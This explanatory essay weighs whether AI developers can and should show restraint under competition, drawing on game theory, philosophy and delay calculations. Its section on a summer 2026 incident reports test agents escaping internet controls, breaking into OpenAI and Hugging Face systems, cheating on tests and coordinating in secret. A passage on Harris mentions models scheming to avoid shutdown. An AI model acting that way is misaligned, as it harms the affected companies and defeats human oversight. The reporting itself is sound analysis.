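# Restraint in Technology Development, and Whether Competition Lets AI Developers Hold Back

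## What restraint means, and how AI developers compete

Restraint in technology development means choosing not to build, train or release a technology when one could, or choosing to do so later, more slowly or for fewer users. A company that lacks the money or skill to build a machine is not showing restraint when it doesn't build it. In artificial intelligence, calls for restraint go back at least to 2023, but they came mostly from outside the leading companies until 2026, when the people running those companies began to make them too.

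### Forms of restraint

Suppose a carmaker works out how to build an engine twice as powerful as any on the road. It can decide never to build the engine. It can build it but delay selling it for a year while its engineers improve the brakes. It can add a little power with each new model, or sell the engine only to licensed racing drivers. Or it can stop all engine work until the brakes pass a test.

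An AI developer has the same options, but restraint in training and restraint in release address different dangers. To train a model, the developer runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. Releasing the model, which lets outsiders use it, is a separate decision. A developer that keeps a trained model in-house limits access to it, but staff can still use it, including to build the next model, and it can still do damage if the developer loses control of it.

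Much of the 2026 debate concerns the difference between slowing and stopping. A pause is a full stop to training or capability research, for a set time or until some condition is met. Pacing means slowing the rate at which the best models improve. Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that training and technical progress would continue under pacing. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and a former US Treasury official, offers an explanation for why the industry prefers pacing. He sees a "collective fatalism" among developers, a belief that if someone can invent a technology, someone eventually will. On that view, an indefinite pause is impractical,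 and the most one can hope for is to slow development enough to get safeguards in place first.

### Alone, on condition, or by agreement

A developer's reasons for holding back may be unrelated to its rivals or depend entirely on them. A shopkeeper who would like to close on Sundays, for example, shows unilateral restraint if she closes regardless of what other shops do. She accepts that she may lose customers to the shop across the road.

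If she closes only as long as the shop across the road also closes, her restraint is conditional. She doesn't have to sign anything or even speak to her competitor. If she sees the other shop open one Sunday, she opens the next.

Restraint is coordinated when competitors agree to hold back and can check that everyone does, as when a town's shopkeepers agree to close on Sundays. Shopkeepers can easily see whether a rival is open, but checking is much harder for AI developers because they cannot see a training run inside a competitor's data centre. Amodei's plan therefore begins with evaluators who would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Without them or something similar, a promise to slow down would be hard to verify, though their presence alone would not slow anything down.

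### The developers and their money

A frontier developer is a company training AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Martin counts four top companies in the United States: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They compete for capital, because a developer must pay for chips, data centres and researchers long before a model earns any money. They also compete for customers, many of whom can easily switch to a rival's model. Finally, they compete for rank, because a reputation for having the best model helps attract both capital and customers.

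OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, still depends on private funding. In spring 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion each. $35 billion of Amazon's investment is conditional on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. OpenAI had expected to go public in 2026, but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. By December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027. It was also seeking up to $20 billion more from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, EconoTimes reported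 in *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had lowered both the amount and the valuation since September because investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was also private until November 19, 2026, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq in the largest initial public offering in history. The company raised $81.3 billion, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares were offered at $83 and opened at $111.50, and for a while the market valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. By mid-afternoon the shares were trading at around $95.

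The other two are parts of larger companies, which can fund an AI laboratory from other income. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. SpaceX went public in June 2026 and earns most of its profit from satellite internet service. Its AI unit lost $1.26 billion in the quarter to June and made an operating profit of $431 million in the next, according to ABC News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% as AI business grows* (2026). SpaceX held $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, about twice as much as nine months earlier, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Google's laboratory, Google DeepMind, is part of Alphabet, a listed company that earns most of its money from advertising. Meta, the owner of Facebook, pays for its models in much the same way.

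The main Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, whose founders CNA profiled in *The faces behind China's AI rise* (2026), along with MiniMax and the e-commerce group Alibaba. MiniMax and Alibaba have listed shares. DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in June 2026, raising $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion, according to China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China’s AI IPO Rush* (2026). It reportedly did so to keep researchers whom rival startups were trying to hire. Under the deal's unusual terms, commercial investors got no votes and agreed not to sell for five years, while a state-backed fund got votes and no such lock-up. DeepSeek hopes to list in Shanghai in 2027. Moonshot was reportedly considering listing in both Hong Kong and Shanghai, partly because it needs cash (Ruberry, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong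 Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, 2026).

How far behind these Chinese companies are matters to anyone in the United States who is thinking of slowing down. A developer's lead is the time a trailing developer would need to reach the leader's present capability. Yap (2026), in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*, puts the Chinese models just months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, on about a tenth of the funds. If that is right, an American developer that stopped for a year while its Chinese rivals carried on would probably lose its lead.

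### Two developers, two choices

A collective action problem is a situation in which each party gains by doing something that leaves them all worse off if everyone does it. A spectator at a stadium can see better by standing up, but if everyone stands, they all get tired and see no better than they did sitting down.

Game theorists study such situations with payoff tables. The table below shows two hypothetical AI developers, A and B, each of which must choose to race or hold back without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for now. A higher number means the developer prefers that outcome after weighing everything it cares about, including profit, reputation, and the danger of a disaster.

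| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 for holding back too and 4 for racing. If B races, A gets 1 for holding back and 2 for racing. So A does better by racing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who are each tempted to testify against the other.

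Trust doesn't help. Let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back. If we now treat the numbers as amounts that can be averaged, holding back is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p to A, and racing is worth 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p. Racing is worth exactly 1 more, even if A is certain that B will hold back.

The game changes if the 4 becomes a 2 in both cells where it appears, one for each developer. The lower payoff could reflect that a developer racing alone wins the market but also runs a serious risk of building something it cannot control, which cancels the extra gain. If B races, A should still race, since 2 is better than 1. But if B holds back, A now gets 3 for holding back and only 2 for racing. This is an assurance game, which some writers call a stag hunt. It is stable when both developers race or both hold back, because neither would want to switch on its own. Which outcome they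 reach depends on what they expect of each other. Racing is now worth 2 to A whatever B does, and holding back is still worth 1 + 2p, so A should hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same.

The two games call for different remedies. In an assurance game, conditional restraint can work if each developer can see what the other is doing. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, that visibility is not enough, because a developer that knows its rival is holding back still does better by racing. The payoffs have to change, and a penalty of 2 for racing while the other side keeps an agreement would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

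Martin writes that the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. That description fits the assurance game better, because in a true prisoner's dilemma such an assurance would give neither company a reason to hold back.

Amodei warns of a "race to the bottom" driven by commercial incentives, a phrase usually applied to competitors who each cut their safety effort because the others do. Anthropic's stated aim has been a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety, so that one developer's good practice pushes others to match it. In the table, that would raise the 1 that a careful developer gets when its rival is reckless.

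### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is one reason to doubt that a developer that slowed down could catch up later. It is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which in turn build better ones. In the full version, as Martin describes it, models would build their successors without relying on human adjustments. In a partial version, models write code and run experiments while people still choose the direction. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, and that this process is starting across the industry.

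To see how this affects a lead, suppose that a developer needs eight months to build its next generation of models, and that each generation cuts the time needed for the following one by a quarter. The generations then take 8, 6, 4.5 and about 3.4 months. A rival on the same schedule that starts three months behind stays three months behind, but that gap grows from less than half a generation at the start to almost a whole one by the fourth. Real progress may not compound so neatly, since experiments need chips and time however capable the model that designs them. But a developer that expects anything like this pattern will see a three-month delay as a bigger setback each year. The pattern also leaves less time to check each model before it helps to build the next, which is Amodei's main reason for wanting to slow down.

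### The incident of summer 2026

The event that did most to set off the 2026 debate took place in July, while OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves. Without being told to, they got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the activity to a research model that the company had never intended to release, and identifies agents trying to cheat on their tests as a primary driver. Agents that were supposed to work separately had found ways to communicate and pooled their efforts. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It published its findings on August 26, the same day as an independent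 investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also drew attention to what OpenAI had not disclosed. No one was hurt, and Amodei judges the economic damage minimal. He worries that a more capable group of agents with the same disposition could do catastrophic harm, and adds that similar though less severe incidents have occurred at other companies, including his own.

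OpenAI's responses included delaying its frontier training runs without waiting for its rivals to do the same. This was restraint, but a company that has just lost control of its own models has reasons to delay that its rivals lack. In September the heads of the leading American developers called for the whole field to slow down. A developer may believe it should hold back but be unable to, or be able to hold back but have good reasons not to, so whether restraint is right and whether a developer can practise it under competition are separate questions.

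## The argument that wisdom requires restraint

The idea that people should hold back from using dangerous powers is much older than AI. Its best-known recent version comes from Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology. He presented it in April 2025 at the TED conference in Vancouver, eight years after warning a TED audience about social media.

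### Harris's narrow path

In his edited text of the talk, *The Narrow Path* (2025), Harris separates the "possible" of a technology, what it could do at its best, from its "probable", what it will most likely do given how its makers earn money. Social media could have given everyone a voice, but the companies made money by holding people's attention, which Harris argues was bound to reward addiction, distraction and political division. He blames this business model for the "most anxious and depressed generation of our lifetime". He recalls that people first dismissed such warnings as a moral panic, then called the harm inevitable when the evidence came in. He believes that different design choices ten years earlier would have prevented it.

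Harris argues that AI has more potential than other technologies because an advance in general intelligence speeds up every science, whereas an advance in rocketry does nothing for biology. The likely outcome depends on who gets that power. Under the option Harris calls "Let It Rip", developers publish their models and governments leave them unregulated. Businesses, laboratories and developing countries would gain, but so would fraudsters, hackers and people who want to make biological weapons, and the likely result is chaos. Under "Lock It Down", a few trusted companies or states keep the strongest models. They would then hold more power than anyone could check, and the likely result is dystopia. Harris's narrow path runs between the two and matches power with responsibility at every level. All three assume that people can control the models, which Harris doubts. He cites tests in which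 models lied and schemed when told that their developers would shut them down.

Companies cut corners anyway. In the talk as he delivered it, *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation* (2025), Harris says that the more shortcuts a company takes to prove it has the latest capabilities, the more money it can raise. He thinks people carry on with something that alarms almost everyone who looks at it closely because they believe it is inevitable. A developer who expects someone else to build the technology sees no point in refusing to build it, so the belief helps to make itself true. Harris says that if nobody on Earth wanted the race, the laws of physics would not force it to happen. He would rather call changing course difficult than call the race inevitable, because people look for ways around a difficulty.

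Near the end of the talk, Harris says that every spiritual tradition makes restraint part of wisdom, and he calls it "a central feature of what it means to be wise". He still wants companies to keep rolling out AI, but under better incentives, and he does not ask for a pause. The modest measures he names include limits on AI companions for children, product liability for developers, and protection for whistleblowers. These would discourage careless releases, but none would directly slow the training of frontier models.

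### The argument step by step

Harris speaks as a campaigner and does not set out his premises. They can be put like this:

1. AI will give people more power than any earlier technology, and its makers cannot yet control it reliably.
2. What a technology does to a society depends mainly on the incentives of the people who build it.
3. The incentives of AI developers reward speed and shortcuts, so the probable result is chaos, dystopia or loss of control.
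4. People can change those incentives, because the race rests on choices and beliefs.
5. A wise person who can hold back from using a power that will probably do terrible harm does so.
6. So wisdom requires people to hold back with AI until the incentives have changed.

Harris bases his claim about incentives on social media alone. He offers no evidence in the talk that the business model caused the rise in anxiety and depression among young people, and other things changed in the same years. Even if he is right about the cause, one case shows only that bad incentives can spoil a technology, not that they usually do.

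His remark about the laws of physics is true, but few developers claim otherwise. A chief executive who calls the race inevitable usually means that her company could not end it by dropping out. Harris's better reply to her is that if everyone knows that everyone else finds the present course unacceptable, the rational choice is to coordinate on another one. That is correct if the developers are in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would all still race despite knowing this.

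### Is restraint part of wisdom?

The argument's moral force depends on the premise that the wise hold back, which Harris supports only by appealing to unnamed spiritual traditions. Greek philosophy offers some support for the premise. The Greek virtue of *sophrosyne* is usually translated as "temperance", but Benjamin Jowett, the Victorian translator of Plato, rendered it as "temperance" in some places and "wisdom" in others.

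Plato also wrote one of the earliest objections. In his dialogue *Charmides*, available in English from the online library Perseus, a young man proposes that temperance is a kind of quietness, doing everything in an orderly and unhurried way. Socrates asks whether it is better to read quickly or slowly, and then about wrestling, learning and deliberating. Each time, the young man agrees that quick is better. Socrates concludes that temperance and slowness cannot be the same, because temperance is always good and slowness often isn't.

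In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that practical wisdom requires restraint. He defines practical wisdom as the ability to reason well about what to do for the sake of a good life, and says that temperance protects this ability. In his view, pleasure and pain distort people's judgements about how to act, though not their judgements about the angles of a triangle, and someone whom pleasure has corrupted can no longer see what is worth aiming at. He also argues that a person who lacks self-control cannot have practical wisdom, because practical wisdom includes being able to act on what one knows.

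On this account, the capacity for restraint is part of wisdom, but holding back is only sometimes wise. Aristotle repeats a saying that one should deliberate slowly but carry out the decision quickly, and he counts good timing as part of deliberating well. He also places courage between cowardice and rashness, and writes that brave people are "keen in the moment of action, but quiet beforehand". If two developers release the same model on the same day, one after weighing the evidence and the other because he could not bear to come second, only the latter has failed in restraint. Applying Aristotle to this case stretches his view a little, since he confined temperance to bodily pleasures and said that people who love honour or learning are neither temperate nor self-indulgent.

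Aristotle also says that nobody deliberates about what he cannot do. If competition made restraint impossible, a developer could not be unwise for failing to hold back. Harris's argument therefore depends on the claim that the race is difficult but not impossible to stop.

### Jonas and the duty to future people

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that traditional ethics was no longer adequate for modern technology. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), he argued that older rules, from loving one's neighbour to Kant's categorical imperative, governed dealings between people alive at the same time. These rules did not need to cover the distant future because human power did not reach that far. The ancients believed that ploughs and fishing nets left the earth and the sea unchanged. The effects of modern technology, however, spread across the planet, build up over generations, often cannot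 be undone, and extend far beyond what people can foresee.

Jonas proposed a new rule, one version of which reads, "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." He admitted that logic alone could not justify it. Kant tested a principle by whether everyone could follow it without contradiction, and there is no contradiction in one generation living well and leaving nothing for the next. The duty to future people needed a deeper foundation, and in 1972 Jonas acknowledged that he did not know where to find one.

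Jonas returned to the problem in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. He gives bad forecasts priority over good ones. He treats action under uncertainty as a wager, and holds that nobody may stake the existence of humanity on it. Suppose a technology has a 99 percent chance of making everyone much richer and a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Someone who goes by the average outcome might accept the gamble if the gain were large enough. Jonas would refuse however large the gain, because future people could lose everything in a bet they never agreed to.

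Jonas thought people had a duty to imagine what might happen to strangers living centuries from now and to let themselves fear for them, because this fear doesn't come naturally. He called this the "heuristics of fear". Ferguson (2025) explains in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* that, on one reading of the phrase, fear helps people discover what they value, since they often notice it only when they might lose it. Jonas considered fear a useful "first word" in moral thinking, but not the last. Ferguson also points out that Jonas's book closes with Aristotle's advice to lean away from the fault to which one is more prone. Jonas was leaning against an age that expected too much of technology, but the same advice would favour boldness in a society that was too timid.

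Harris treats restraint as a mark of wisdom. Jonas instead wrote that modern technology forces people to make choices that require supreme wisdom, which nobody has, and that ignorance of the consequences is itself a reason for "responsible restraint" as the next best thing to wisdom. Jonas's argument is stronger because it doesn't require agreement about how wise people behave. But people also don't know the consequences of holding back, and Jonas needs a reason to fear those consequences less.

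### Joy and relinquishment

Bill Joy, co-founder and then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, turned similar fears into a proposal in *Why the future doesn’t need us* (2000), an essay in *Wired* magazine. He worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things at the scale of atoms) because their products might copy themselves. After a single accident, a self-copying machine or microbe can keep spreading, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Building a nuclear weapon had also required rare materials and secret information, but Joy expected small groups would soon be able to do comparable damage with knowledge alone.

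Joy considered other responses to the danger and rejected them. Settling other planets would leave most people behind. A defensive shield of microscopic machines, which the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed as an immune system for the biosphere, might attack the biosphere itself. That left relinquishment, by which Joy meant restricting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge in order to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous. This goes much further than anything Harris asks for, because a company can release a delayed product later, while Joy thought some knowledge should not be pursued at all.

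Bill Joy's model for relinquishing dangerous technologies was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. It is one of several precedents whose relevance to AI is disputed. Joy expected commercial technologies to be harder to relinquish. Inspectors would need access to company facilities and computer networks, and scientists would need a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and the courage to report violations. *Wired* published his essay in April 2000. By early May, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000) had replied that his thoughts about relinquishment were "unrealistic".

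Joy's forecasts have a mixed record. He thought it quite likely that within 20 years engineers would make the breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build things atom by atom and could copy themselves. More than 25 years later, nobody has built one. His expectation that computers would be powerful enough for intelligent robots by 2030 looks much better. Jonas thought it unjust to mock alarmists if things turned out well, because "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", as he wrote in a passage that appears in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*. But this defence only covers warnings that people acted on, and nanotechnology researchers did not give up their field. Assemblers were harder to build than Joy had supposed, and a society that gave extra weight to every such forecast would give up a good deal without any benefit.

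### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a more formal version of Jonas's rule for governments. A forerunner of it entered German environmental policy in the mid-1970s. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses several wordings in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). A weak one, in the Rio Declaration that a United Nations conference adopted in 1992, says that governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A strong one comes from the Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists wrote in 1998. It calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

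For AI, the weak version would allow a government to require secure test environments before anyone had proved that models could break out of them. The strong version would forbid developers from training a new model until they had shown it would do no harm.

Sunstein mostly accepts the weak version. People buy smoke alarms and wear seat belts without expecting a fire or a crash, and he agrees that a small chance of disaster can justify a large expense. He objects that the strong version "leads in no direction at all", because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. A new medicine may injure patients if regulators approve it quickly, but other patients may die waiting for it if regulators insist on years of trials. Regulators who followed the strong principle consistently could neither approve the medicine nor delay it.

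Sunstein argues that so many people think it gives clear advice because they apply it to only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than gains they never had, so they notice the injury from a new medicine more than the cure that came late. They tend to assume that nature is benign and that danger comes from human intervention. They also worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, often without asking how probable they are. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers makes the news, while nobody can name the patients who would have lived if a better model had arrived a year sooner. The case against restraint starts from such costs of delay.

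The usual reply is to limit the rule to harm that is catastrophic or irreversible. A society that delays a useful technology can normally still adopt it later, though too late for those who die in the meantime, but it cannot try again after permanently losing control of a technology. Harris made a similar point in a March 2026 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification. He said that an AI that cures cancer does nothing to prevent another AI from escaping human control, while an escape could cancel the benefit of the cure.

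This reply saves the principle from Sunstein's objection only when catastrophe is possible on just one side, which is often not the case. The same models that might help someone start a pandemic might help others stop one, so some of AI's benefits do prevent disasters, contrary to Harris's general claim. If both building AI and not building it could end in catastrophe, the narrower rule forbids both and again leaves no permissible choice. Choosing between them then requires comparing how likely and how bad the two catastrophes are.

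The narrower rule also needs a threshold, because almost any powerful technology could conceivably cause a catastrophe. Joy recounts that before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, and they went ahead. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so the expected death toll was about 7,000, not counting future generations. Jonas's rule would have forbidden the test. Edward Teller, the physicist whose calculation had raised the alarm, later said he had been able to rule out the danger entirely.

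### Who should hold back, and for how long

One reason to wait, suggested by Teller's experience, is that waiting can show whether a danger is real. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its new model would cause a catastrophe, with a loss of 10,000 units of whatever it values. If the danger exists, a year of testing has a 50 percent chance of finding it, but the delay loses 20 units of benefits. On average, testing saves 0.01 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 50 units, so it is worth doing. If the tests find nothing, the chance of danger falls to about 0.5 percent, and another year of equally good testing saves about 25 units. If that year's tests also find nothing, the developer should release the model, because a third year would save only about 13 units, less than the 20 lost by waiting.

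Different numbers would change the answer completely. If testing reveals nothing, there is no reason to delay. If the loss includes every future generation, it may be large enough to justify almost any delay, even an indefinite one. Harris, Jonas and Joy give no such figures, so their arguments can support either a few months of extra testing or the permanent abandonment of a technology, depending on the numbers one assumes.

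The calculation also leaves out rivals. If another company is about to release an equally dangerous model, the developer's two years of testing may not prevent any harm, and it is unclear whether the developer still has a duty to wait.

Jonas's answer would probably depend on the size of the developer. He addressed his rule to public policy because he thought private conduct was too small to affect the future of humanity. Arguably, though, a frontier developer's decisions could have effects on the scale he had in mind. But his rule concerns effects, so if a company's restraint has none, the rule requires at most that the company support laws that would bind everyone.

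Joy put more of the burden on individuals. He wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop his own work on software if he came to believe that it made the world worse, and he endorsed the physicist Hans Bethe's call for scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction. He did not say whether that duty would remain if someone equally capable would take over the work. Aristotle's view gives more support to such a duty, because he held that good action is an end in itself, so a person can have reason to refuse to take part in something bad even when refusing changes nothing. Harris mostly avoids the problem, because the "we" who could choose another path in his talk is all of humanity. The difficulty in stopping alone is that a single developer has to decide without knowing whether the rest will follow.

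## The argument that holding back does more harm than good

Opponents of restraint make three independent arguments. The first is that if AI is delayed, people it could have saved will die. The second is that delay lets less careful rivals, above all in China, take the lead. The third is that the companies calling for restraint want rules that would protect them from competition.

### The victims of delay

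In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He meant deaths that AI might prevent, from car crashes, pandemics and other common causes, and he called letting them happen "a form of murder". He counted the precautionary principle among his enemies and blamed it for the West's failure to build more nuclear power stations.

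Andreessen also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture about 2 percent of its value and society gets the rest. If that holds for AI, a developer that delays a product loses far less than the public does. Andreessen doesn't mention that the developer would also bear only a small part of the harm if the product caused a disaster. He doesn't estimate how many lives are at stake or how likely a catastrophe is, and he dismisses "existential risk" as one of the slogans of a campaign against technology.

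The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument with numbers in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). His 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to persuade people that AI might destroy humanity, and he still thinks it might. He now compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation will eventually die of the disease. Similarly, about 170,000 people already die every day, and Bostrom expects that superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, including old age.

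His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live without it, and that with it everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk below about 97 percent is worth taking. This figure depends on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

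### When waiting pays

Almost nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching. A developer can usually wait a while and make the technology safer. Let p₀ be the probability of a catastrophe if the developer goes ahead now and p₁ the probability if it waits. L is the loss in a catastrophe, and B is the benefit that people forgo during the delay. Waiting pays if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > B.

Suppose the catastrophe would kill all 8.3 billion people alive, and AI would prevent half of the roughly 62 million deaths that occur each year at Bostrom's rate. Waiting a year would then mean 31 million deaths that AI would have prevented. If a year of safety work cuts the risk from 5 percent to 4 percent, it saves 0.01 × 8.3 billion = 83 million lives on average, so the developer should wait. If it cuts the risk only from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, it saves about 17 million, so the developer should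 go ahead.

The second answer changes if AI cures diseases but not ageing. Most of the 31 million would then be old, and might gain ten years each, or 310 million years of life in total. A catastrophe would take 40 years from the average person, so the 17 million lives saved by the delay come to more than 660 million years, and the developer should wait.

Bostrom goes further and works out how long to wait. He assumes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate r. With m₀ as the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ as the rate after a successful one, the best delay in years is

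t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this comes out negative. The table gives some of the delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
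| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best when safety work progresses at a moderate pace, because waiting is pointless if the work is slow and need not last long if it is very fast. The best delay also depends on how much people care about the distant future. If people value each year of life 3 percent less than the year before, the advice for a 50 percent risk that nobody can reduce changes from launching immediately to never launching.

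Bostrom's model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. He assumes that everyone has a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years. But 62 million people die each year, only about 0.75 percent of those alive, because most people will die decades from now. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, launching immediately is the best choice in his model for any starting risk below about 19 percent. With the actual death rate, that threshold falls to about 6 percent. The correction matters less for long delays, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

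A bigger limitation, which Bostrom states openly, is that he counts only people who already exist. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compares the danger of launching AI with the danger that something else destroys civilisation in the meantime. In this model, humanity should wait as long as safety work lowers the first danger faster than the second builds up. Suppose the AI risk starts at 5 percent and falls by a tenth each year, while other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance each year of ending civilisation. The best wait is then about 16 years, until the AI risk is just under 1 percent. For the same starting risk and rate of progress, the best delay in Bostrom's table is zero. Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent.

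The surgery analogy also leaves out consent, since a heart patient decides only for himself and whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that he is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. He is someone whose life expectancy Bostrom hopes to increase, but he finds the case for speeding up "abhorrent". Jonas would have objected even if most people agreed to the gamble. But people who die waiting for a cure didn't consent to the delay either. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so a policy that suits healthy people in rich countries may be unfair to them.

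### What the extra time is for

Waiting reduces the risk only if people can do something useful with the time. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful, for at least six months. Critics asked what the laboratories would do with those months.

Amodei thinks there was no good answer at the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive in sophisticated ways, so researchers could not use them to study those dangers. He compares trying to do so to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 models could deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. He believes an extra year or two of research before models reach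 critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei thinks p₀ − p₁ was close to zero in 2023 and is large now. He is a little unfair to the letter, which did propose that developers and outside experts use the pause to write shared safety rules and have independent auditors check them. That work didn't need more capable models. Amodei's plan now starts with outside evaluators, and companies could have begun working out in 2023 how to admit them, with or without a pause.

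Bostrom agrees that time is worth more once researchers have the dangerous system to study. In one version of his model, safety work then removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent for the next year, and much less after that. If the system already exists and the starting risk is 20 percent, the best delay is 1.3 years. Bostrom assumes these rates, and Amodei doesn't measure the benefit of extra time either. Still, Bostrom, a leading critic of long pauses, and Amodei, a leading advocate of slowing down, arrive at similar lengths of time.

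Bostrom and Amodei disagree about when to slow down. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should hurry until the system is ready, then pause briefly before using it fully. Amodei wants to slow down now. Bostrom's plan works best if there is a clear moment when the system is ready but not yet dangerous. If each model helps to build the next, developers may not recognise that moment until it has passed. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that developers need enough time at every stage to make sure the next one is safe, even if AI models do most of the safety research.

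A pause can also increase the risk. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this might happen. If a pause comes too early and nothing goes wrong, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help. If it exempts national security, work may move to the military. If chips and algorithms keep improving while training stops, models may improve abruptly once training resumes, leaving people less time to adapt than steady progress would. Most of these objections apply to a long pause imposed by governments. Bostrom finds it less worrying when a leading developer uses part of its lead for extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a rival catches up.

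Some supporters of pacing deny that it would delay the benefits much. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, writes that opponents of pacing want AI to go fast, but that many supporters would accept progress even faster than those opponents have in mind. The supporters mainly want to prevent the far greater acceleration that they expect from recursive self-improvement. This may be a good reason for the two sides to compromise, but a delay would still mean the death of any patient whom faster progress would have saved, even if nobody had expected progress to be that fast.

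### Handing the lead to China

Andreessen warned in his manifesto that technologically weak democracies lose to "their autocratic rivals". This objection became common in September 2026, when the heads of the leading American developers called for a slowdown. President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026). Berkowitz observed in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart.

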